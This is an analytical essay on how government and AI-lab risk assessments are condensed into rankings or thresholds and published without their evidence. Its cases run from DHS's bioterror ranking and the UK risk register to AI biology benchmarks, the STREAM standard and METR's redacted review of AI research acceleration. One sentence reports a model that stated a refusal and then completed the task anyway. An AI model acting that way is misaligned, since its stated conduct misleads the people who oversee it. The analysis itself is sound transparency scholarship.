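In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. DHS and its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, finished the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents, and its main product was a ranking of them by risk, because officials elsewhere in government had told DHS they expected one. The ranking was secret, so the readers who lost information when the assessment was reduced to a ranking were officials with security clearances. DHS declassified parts of the assessment for a 2008 review by the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and much of what the public knows about the method comes from that review.

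The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of that review, explains how the ranking worked. Analysts broke an attack into a chain of 17 steps, which included the attackers' choice of target and agent and the defenders' chances of stopping them. For each step, experts estimated the probability of every possible outcome, given what had happened earlier in the chain. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that whole scenario, then multiplied the result by the deaths the scenario would cause:

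risk of an agent = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × deaths if it happens)

One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. A typical scenario might have a probability of one in ten billion and a toll of tens of thousands. The computer repeated the calculation 500 times with different probabilities drawn from the experts' ranges, so the ranking showed an average and a spread for each agent.

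DHS then divided every figure by the total for all 28 agents, so that the averages added up to 1, and left the total out of its report. Suppose there were only three agents, with expected deaths of 600, 300 and 100. The report would show 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would still show those numbers if better detectors cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds. The National Research Council likewise noted that a threefold reduction in harm would not have changed any result in the report. An official could see which agent was worst, but not how bad it was or whether the government's spending was working.

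Without the original figures, the reviewers couldn't reproduce any result or check it by other means. They guessed that DHS had left the figures out to make its estimates seem less stark. Secrecy doesn't explain the omission, because the original figures would have had the same protection as the divided ones.

The National Research Council's more basic objection was to giving a terrorist's choices fixed probabilities. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can watch what defenders do and change plans. Suppose experts think a group has an 80 percent chance of choosing agent A and a 20 percent chance of choosing agent B, and that either would kill 1,000 people. The government then buys a vaccine that would reduce deaths from an attack with A to 100. With fixed probabilities, expected deaths fall from 1,000 to 280. But if the group hears about the vaccine and switches to B, expected deaths stay at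 1,000. The Council wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice from the attackers' aims and options, rather than take it from experts.

Five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that anyone applying the same method before September 11, 2001, would have multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed an attack on the World Trade Center as insignificant. This analogy is weaker than the argument it supports, because a small expected toll is correct if the probability really is small. The vaccine example is more damaging because the model gets a policy's effect wrong even if the experts' original probabilities were right.

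In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that the reviewers' alternative models assumed attackers knew which choices would do the most harm, which the US government could not always predict. A simpler method that DHS had run in parallel matched 75 to 80 percent of its priorities. The reply answers the charge that DHS ignored terrorists' aims, but it doesn't solve the vaccine problem, because a probability estimated before the vaccine existed stays the same until analysts revise it.

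A ranking also hides simple mistakes. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacks stop at the first failure, a group that has succeeded once can expect 1/(1 − *p*) successes in total. For *p* = 0.9, that is 10. The formula in the DHS assessment gave 1.25, and a later replacement gave 91. DHS maintained that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that this error had not affected the results. Someone who had only the ranking could not have noticed the error or checked DHS's claim.

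The National Research Council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008), DHS promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The British government classifies its National Security Risk Assessment but publishes its ratings in a public version, the National Risk Register, which it has issued since 2008. Both describe each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is a basis for planning rather than a prediction. It is the worst plausible form of the event after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations.

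Officials give each scenario a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, then plot it on a grid. They score impact on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine these into one number. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gives these bands for likelihood and for two of the measures of impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
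|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The bands are wide so that the grid can cover both rail accidents and pandemics. An event with a 1 percent chance of killing 41 people and an event with a 5 percent chance of killing 200 both score 3 for likelihood and 3 for deaths, although the second has an expected toll about 24 times as high (10 deaths compared with 0.41). The top band has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,500 people gets the same score for deaths as a pandemic that kills 800,000.

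Uncertainty can separate two risks in one cell even further. Take two invented risks, each with an estimated 3 percent chance of happening:

- **A flood.** Long records put the chance between 2 and 4 percent and the deaths between 80 and 120, with 100 as the best estimate.
- **A new kind of attack.** It has never happened, and experts' guesses about its likelihood run from 0.1 to 20 percent. They expect 100 deaths but see a 1 in 20 chance that the attack, if it came, would kill 20,000.

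If officials set the 20,000 deaths aside as a highly unlikely variation, both risks go into the same cell. Yet the flood's expected toll is 3 deaths (0.03 × 100), while the attack's is about 33 (0.03 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20,000)). The two risks also call for different decisions. A government could decide to build flood defenses based on the evidence it has, but it might first fund research into the attack.

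The 2023 register partly deals with this. Each risk with its own page has a small chart with lines extending from the dot to show uncertainty. The main grid, which is easier to reproduce and remember, has no such lines. It puts drought in the same cell as a malicious drone incident, although officials can consult long weather records to assess drought and must judge somebody's intentions to assess a drone incident.

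That edition disclosed far more than earlier ones. For the first time, the government took the register's structure and content directly from the classified assessment. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020. According to The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023), the newly public risks included disruption to global energy supplies and the malicious use of drones, both of which the government rated "moderate" in impact with a likelihood of 0.2 to 1 percent.

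For the most sensitive risks, officials grouped several scenarios and plotted their average score. This protects the individual scores, but a group labeled "moderate" may contain a catastrophe. For example, four attacks with impact scores of 2, 2, 3 and 5 average 3. Other risks had no public score, including a conventional attack on the UK mainland, as CLTR noted.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

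The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, identified five major flaws in how the government had assessed risk before the pandemic. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, planned to cope with a disease rather than to stop it spreading, and paid too little attention to how one emergency can set off others. They had also neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people, and had connected their assessments only loosely to plans.

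Relying on a single scenario for each risk distorted the ratings the most. The classified assessment had one scenario for pandemic influenza and one for any other new infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, the influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths and the other had 200. Such a low figure made it seem that the country did not need to prepare separately for a pandemic of anything but influenza.

Officials had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. In 2013, the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens had called an event of that kind likely but warned that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The assessment still included a number because its five-point scale had no way to record that an estimate wasn't possible.

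The two figures were not comparable because the influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures, while the other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Part of the gap between 820,000 and 200 therefore came from assumptions about the response rather than differences between the diseases. The Inquiry found that the assessments did not always state such assumptions.

Like the gap in the 45-minute claim, these faults began in the classified text, but outside epidemiologists might have objected sooner if they had seen the assumptions. The public figures also did not always match the classified ones. According to CLTR, the 2017 register gave an estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new disease other than influenza, while the classified 2016 assessment had given a range of 101 to 1,000.

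Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible Cabinet Office secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her team lacked the capacity to prepare multiple pandemic scenarios. Her objection is partly fair, because the register covers dozens of risks and every extra scenario needs its own evidence. But the Inquiry considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable after SARS and a related disease, MERS, and called the lack of such a scenario a fundamental error. It also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood, which they often cannot estimate with much confidence, and to plan for unlikely events too.

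In its formal response, the UK Government (2025) kept the reasonable worst-case scenario as its benchmark for general emergency capabilities. It promised to show other scenarios more prominently and to pilot, by 2026, a method that considers how prepared the country is instead of how likely an event is. The ratings remain coarse. The BCI, an institute for business continuity professionals, reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that the government's July 2026 register rated both a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as potentially catastrophic and highly likely.

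### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers compress their results further than the British government does, because a capability threshold has only two sides and the register's grid has 25 cells. A threshold in biology usually describes a real-world outcome, such as a model giving substantial help to a novice who wants to make a weapon. Nobody can safely test that outcome, so evaluators use written questions, computer tasks and uplift trials with novices instead. The developer then judges what the results imply and reports that the model is "below" or "at" the threshold.

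Reducing an assessment to a rating takes a lot of judgment, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show. In April 2026, the biosecurity organization SecureBio (2026) examined two versions of the model before its release. The later version answered 52 percent of the questions correctly on a test of practical virology, more than any human expert who had taken it. A developer could accurately describe this result as "wrong on almost half the questions" or as "better than all the experts", but the first description would make a reader more likely to place the model below a threshold, and the second above it.

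Refusals make the scores hard to compare. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, the model scored 64.7 percent. Two other models did better on the questions they answered, but one refused more than 90 percent of the test and the other 35 percent. Counting refusals as wrong answers better reflects what an ordinary user would get from a model, while excluding them better reflects what the model knows, which matters if someone gets around its safeguards. Excluding them may also inflate the score if the remaining questions are few and easy. SecureBio also found cases in which GPT-5.5 stated a refusal and then completed part or all of the task.

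The answer may also depend on who is using the model. Three of SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They thought the model's withholding of practical detail probably made it less useful to novices, but that its high-level advice might help experienced people. A developer whose threshold concerned only novices could truthfully report "below" without telling readers whether the model helps experienced people.

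Trials with people measure uplift more directly, but small ones leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at an uplift of 25 percentage points. In its trial, 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 20 succeed without it, an uplift of 15 points. That is below the threshold, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44 points, so the trial can't rule out an uplift far above 25 points.

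Some developers respond to such doubt with a precautionary classification, treating a model as if it had reached a threshold because they can't rule out that it has. The same trial then leads to a rating of "at" the threshold instead of "below" it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it hadn't determined that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with weapons. The approach is sensible where adding unneeded safeguards would do much less harm than omitting needed ones.

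A rating's meaning depends on the rule used to assign it, which readers can't tell from the rating alone. "At the threshold" may describe a model that clearly helped novices in a trial, or one whose tests were too weak to settle the matter. "Below the threshold" is a stronger claim if the developer had to rule out the danger than if it merely found no proof of it. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its disputed threshold for AI research, it gave another basis, its expectations about future models.

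### Biology tests that have stopped being informative

A test can support the rating "below" only if a dangerous model would do noticeably better on it than a safe one. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks, which still distinguish between models and which researchers have theorized are relevant to real-world risks.

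The study used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Take an older model with θ = 1 and a newer one with θ = 3, and set a to 1. On an easy question with b = −2, their chances are 95 and 99 percent, so the question barely distinguishes them. On a hard question with b = 3, their chances are 12 and 50 percent.

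Suppose a benchmark has 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones. The older model would score about 87 percent and the newer one about 94 percent. A reader who saw only the totals might think little had changed, although the newer model's success rate on the hard questions had roughly quadrupled. If those questions concern the steps that stop most would-be attackers, that reader would miss the most important result. It is uncertain whether they do, because RAND's description of the difficult tasks rests on theory about what an attacker would need.

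Comparisons with people can stop being informative even earlier. GPT-5.5 beat all the experts on SecureBio's molecular biology test with a score of only 56.2 percent, and previous OpenAI models had already beaten them. Describing a model as "better than every expert" can't show any further improvement, even though the score can keep rising for years.

### What ratings do well

Even so, an official who must choose between flood defenses and vaccine stocks needs some common scale. Without a published one, the money may go to the most vivid danger. A scale also allows comparisons over time, and a threshold set in advance can hold a developer to a commitment. If a company publishes only a long discussion of each new model, it can decide afterward that the latest results were not so worrying.

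These benefits last only while the scale stays the same. In 2023, the British government lengthened the period over which it assesses accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. A hazard with a steady 0.4 percent chance each year has about a 0.8 percent chance of occurring in two years and a 2 percent chance in five, so it would have moved up a column without becoming any more likely in a given year. The government kept the two-year period for malicious threats, so a flood and a terrorist attack in the same column can have quite different chances of happening this year.

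Ratings also let a government publish something about dangers it could not discuss in detail. The British grid has cells for smaller, medium and larger attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the labels don't identify any particular weapon. A ranking of named pathogens, like the one DHS produced, reveals much more and would be an attention hazard if it became public.

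A rating can usually state its uncertainty without revealing secrets. The lines beside the dots in the British register show how unsure officials are without exposing an informant or a weakness in a power station. A developer could likewise state whether "at the threshold" means that a capability was shown or only that it was not ruled out, without helping an attacker.

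## Publishing conclusions without the evidence

An author can publish every conclusion in full, with its confidence level, and still withhold the evidence. Readers can compare the conclusions with each other, with other people's findings and with later events, but they can't check whether the evidence supports them. If someone who has seen the evidence disputes a conclusion, outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

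### The 2017 assessment of Russian interference

On December 9, 2016, President Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to report on Russia's activities during that year's US presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency finished a highly classified assessment on December 30. *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (US Intelligence Community, 2017), the public version, followed on January 6. The agencies wrote that its conclusions were "identical" to those of the classified text and that they had made only minor edits for readability. But they left out the full supporting information, including specific intelligence on key parts of the Russian campaign, explaining that publishing it would reveal sources or methods and make it harder to collect intelligence in future.

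The agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to damage Hillary Clinton and weaken trust in American democracy. They also assessed that Putin and the Russian government "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in the second judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

The agencies avoided the main faults of the 2002 White Paper on Iraq. They kept the phrase "we assess", named the agency that was less sure, and defined their confidence levels in an annex. High confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources. Moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information that was not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for a higher level.

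Critics complained at once that the public version contained almost no proof, and The New York Times noted that it lacked the hard evidence many Americans had been waiting for. The public version's longest annex was a 2012 study of RT, a Russian state broadcaster whose programs anyone could watch, so readers got the most support for the claims they could most easily check themselves.

The agencies had a real reason for secrecy. In 2019, American news organizations reported that the CIA had moved an informant with access to the Kremlin out of Russia in 2017. Even a vague description of how the agencies knew what Putin wanted might have endangered such a person.

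Some of the missing evidence came out later. In July 2018, special counsel Robert Mueller indicted 12 Russian military intelligence officers, named their units, and described how they had stolen and released Democratic Party emails. The public could now compare the agencies' claims about hacking with a detailed account, but no comparable account of Putin's aims appeared.

In April 2020, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence endorsed the assessment in a bipartisan review. The senators found a coherent and well-constructed basis for it and no political pressure on the analysts. They also thought the difference in confidence between the NSA and the other two agencies was justified. But officials had blacked out much of the committee's text, so readers who doubted the agencies had to trust the senators instead.

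### The dispute of 2025

In May 2025, John Ratcliffe, CIA director in Trump's second term, asked the agency's analysts to review how their predecessors had written the most highly classified version of the assessment. Their *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concentrated on the word "aspired". The Washington Examiner's *CIA finds ‘anomalies’ in 2016 report on Russian election interference* lists the main complaints: a rushed timetable, unequal access to restricted information, a marginal role for the National Intelligence Council (which normally coordinates such papers), and too much involvement by agency heads.

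The reviewers questioned whether the "aspired" judgment deserved high confidence. They reported that the two leaders of the CIA's Russia center had asked John Brennan, then the director, to remove it because they considered it weakly supported and unnecessary. However, TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025) explains that the reviewers did not dispute the conclusion itself or the "quality and credibility" of the secret CIA report on which the judgment mainly relied.

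Ratcliffe's own account was much harsher than the review's. The Japan Times points out that the review called the overall assessment "defensible" late in an eight-page note, while Ratcliffe accused Obama-era officials on social media of having "manipulated intelligence". DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused Ratcliffe of encouraging the rewriting of history.

Three weeks after the review came out, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released a report that Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee had written in 2020. The House staff accepted that Russia had interfered but argued that the "aspired" judgment rested on one unclear sentence fragment, which CIA officers had read differently, and that intelligence pointing the other way had been ignored. In a press release, ODNI added that Brennan had ordered the use of reports that the CIA had held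 back as substandard. It quoted a CIA officer's objection that "we don't have direct information that Putin wanted to get Trump elected".

The House Intelligence Committee's Democrats responded with *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report*, which points out that the CIA's reviewers had praised the 2016 authors for identifying gaps in the intelligence and stating their confidence clearly. The memo also denies that the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump by a former British spy, contributed to the conclusions. The 2016 authors had summarized the dossier in a classified annex. The CIA's reviewers objected that the main classified text cited this annex as part of the support for the "aspired" judgment, which gave unproven claims too much standing. Both accounts could be true, since an author can cite something without depending on it. Readers of the public version could see neither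 the annex nor the citation.

The public version did not reveal the exact words of the disputed fragment, how the source had learned Putin's views, or what the other intelligence contained, so readers could not settle the argument. Publishing this evidence could have shown outsiders whether the two sides disagreed about the source's reliability or about the meaning of a phrase. It might not have produced agreement, because senators and House staff with access to the secret material also reached different conclusions.

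In 2017, the best available clue that one judgment was weakly supported was that the NSA had only moderate confidence in it. The agencies defined that level as indicating a plausible judgment without enough corroboration, which is close to what the CIA's reviewers wrote eight years later. Their criticism mainly concerned how confident the agencies should have been in that judgment, and it did not support the broader claim that officials had invented Russian interference.

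### The origins of Covid-19

The US agencies have also published several conclusions about whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident, especially at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In August 2021, after a 90-day review that President Joe Biden ordered, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of about two pages. It gave the number of agencies on each side without naming them, and attributed their differences largely to how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and gaps in both. A fuller declassified version followed in October, with more of the arguments but little of the intelligence.

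Congress wanted the underlying intelligence made public. In March 2023, Biden signed the COVID-19 Origin Act, which had passed both houses without opposition. It required the Director of National Intelligence to declassify all information about possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic, including the names, symptoms and roles of institute researchers who had fallen ill in autumn 2019. The act allowed redactions only to protect sources and methods.

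The Director's office answered in June 2023 with a report of about ten pages. It confirmed that several researchers had been ill, and that some of their symptoms were consistent with Covid-19 but could have had other causes. It did not name the researchers. The agencies thought the illnesses supported neither explanation. To test that view, a reader needed the details Congress had asked for, such as who had which symptoms and when.

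The agencies' published positions changed as follows:

| Date | Animal origin more likely | Laboratory origin more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | One agency | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI and Department of Energy | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | No change announced | CIA joins the FBI and Department of Energy | One agency |

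The 2023 report stated that the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory origin "for different reasons" but did not give the reasons. Readers could not tell whether the agencies had reached that conclusion from independent evidence, which would strengthen the case for it, or whether each found the other's reasons unconvincing, which would make their agreement mean much less.

In January 2025, two days after the Senate confirmed John Ratcliffe as its director, the CIA announced that it now judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. It added that both explanations remained plausible. Officials said the change came from a new look at existing intelligence, which the agency did not publish.

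Such an announcement can exaggerate a small change. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the CIA's analysts raised their estimate of the chance of a laboratory origin from 49 to 52 percent. They would have switched sides while hardly changing their minds. Another agency at 48 percent would count as an opponent, although the two almost agreed. Counting agencies as votes is also misleading because they share much of the same evidence.

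Later disclosures have not supplied the missing evidence. In March 2025, two German newspapers revealed that Germany's foreign intelligence service had privately estimated in 2020 that there was an 80 to 95 percent chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident. The public still could not examine most of the material behind that estimate. In June 2025, an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) found that most of the available scientific evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not supplied. The WHO had also asked governments for their intelligence reports.

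### A checklist for AI test results

AI developers can describe most features of a test without helping anyone build a weapon, whereas intelligence agencies often can't describe their evidence without exposing a person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out which features of a test readers need. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Its first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

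The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the model report should state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The ability tested, and the attacker and type of attack it relates to | A test of expert skills may reveal little about novices |
| | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | A score alone has no clear meaning |
| | A sample question and answer | To see how difficult and realistic the test is |
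| Test and grading | The number of questions | A short test gives a less certain score |
| | The answer format and scoring method | Models can guess on multiple-choice questions |
| | Who wrote the answer key, and who checked it | Errors in the key distort the score |
| If people grade | Who the graders were | They may lack the right expertise |
| | How they graded | Knowing which answers came from a model could bias them |
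| | How far they agreed | Disagreement may mean that the questions are ambiguous |
| If a model grades | Which model, with any modifications | Some models favor answers from related models |
| | Its instructions and procedure | Vague instructions give erratic grades |
| | Whether anyone checked its grades against other graders' | It may make systematic mistakes |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model | An early version may be weaker than the released one |
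| | Which safeguards were active | Refusals can hide ability |
| | The prompts, tools and other techniques | A halfhearted attempt gives a low score |
| Performance | Typical results, such as the average and the best | One figure may be unrepresentative |
| | The uncertainty and the number of runs | A small difference may be chance |
| | Results under other conditions | A change of method may change the answer |
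| If people set the baseline | Who they were, and how the evaluators recruited them | "Expert" can mean many things |
| | Their scores, and how their test differed from the model's | The comparison may be unfair |
| | How the evaluators got them to do their best | Hurried or unmotivated people score badly |
| If they did not | Why a human comparison was unsuitable or impractical | To see whether the omission is reasonable |
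| | Another comparison, with an explanation | Readers still need a reference point |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, and how the evidence led to it | To follow the argument |
| | What results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer chose them in advance | To see whether the model could have failed |
| | Predictions of near-term performance | To prepare, and to check the developer's judgment later |
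| | How long staff had to interpret the results before release | Haste causes mistakes |
| | Notable disagreements about the results | Colleagues may have seen more danger |

Few tests need to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to one kind of grading or baseline. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion fully, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report meets the minimum for the number of questions by stating how many the model answered. If the evaluators used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the length of the original and explaining how they chose the subset.

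McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion on the meaning of scores with a hypothetical laboratory test. Before running it, the evaluators declare that a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A score of 60 percent or more would be only weak evidence of danger and require further tests. Readers then know that a score of 55 percent is much stronger evidence that the model lacks these skills than a score of 65 percent is that it is dangerous.

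The standard allows partial disclosure of sensitive details. A developer can black out the pathogen and the procedure in a sample question and still show that the model had to write a long protocol rather than recall one fact. If even that reveals too much, the developer can, without losing points, give the details to an independent body and publish that body's attestation.

STREAM rates the quality of reporting, not safety, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test honestly, and a safe model can have a poor report. The information must also appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. That rule is strict, but it saves readers from having to piece the evidence together from many documents.

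### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predated STREAM. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors discussed their differences and invited the companies to object.

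| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These counts are generous because they treat partial compliance as full compliance. Under the half-point rule, 11 of 20 could score from 5.5 to 11 points.

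Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one of the three developers' reports, and 16 were met at least partly. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had been willing to publish. For example, all three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google reported the statistical uncertainty of its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores.

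Such omissions can change what a result seems to mean. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder form of the virology test than Gemini did.

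The test's format also affected OpenAI's result. The company used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 percent. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which required them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not that an easier test might hide an improvement. This was hardly concealment, since SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

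Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and how to make them. Readers couldn't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A single redacted question would have made that clear.

None of the developers met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of their elicitation techniques and no concrete statement of what results would have changed their conclusions. Security and trade secrets might justify withholding some details of the questions and techniques. They are weaker reasons for withholding the statement, because a sentence such as "we would have reported the threshold as crossed if the model had beaten experts on four of these six tests" would not help an attacker. OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain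 how it would combine the results.

These scores are limited because they cover only three reports from one season, the scorers left out uplift trials with people, and all three scorers had helped to write the standard. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed and wanted others to repeat the exercise on newer models.

Evidence about 2026 reports comes from narrower reviews, mostly about AI research rather than biology. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of a sudden improvement in another model,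 Claude Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to human researchers rather than AI. It called this its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, had far more access than an ordinary outside evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of the data, given in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics and forecasts for a future model ("RSI"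 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

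The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's own figures for its earlier progress may have been too low, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster than it was. A reader with only the benchmark results could reasonably believe the acceleration was either modest or dramatic.

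METR's conclusion also depended on evidence that readers can't see. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its highest-level conclusions. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

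Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than protecting trade secrets, because speeding up rivals could also increase the danger the study examined. But the redactions serve Anthropic's commercial interest equally well, and outsiders can't judge how much each one protects. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

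The redactions matter most for METR's explanation of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but called that figure subjective and very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, pointed out that the reasons for giving AI most of the credit were redacted. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) stressed in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

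Without that evidence, Cotra could still test whether the public figures were compatible. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must supply the whole acceleration and improve more than twice as fast. Suppose each had supplied half of the old rate. Algorithmic progress would then have to triple, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Cotra allowed for a factor of two to three. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

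rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Raising the rate two- to threefold without extra computing power requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times, since new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

The two figures fit surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labor counted for two-thirds instead of half, the required increase before Cotra's final adjustment would be about three to five times. The exercise shows only that a doubling caused by AI is possible.

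Even full publication would leave room for dispute. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently, which makes METR's judgment harder to take on trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These facts can help readers decide whether to trust METR, but readers can't use them to check its estimate. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the study at all, but urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

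## Withholding details that could help an attacker

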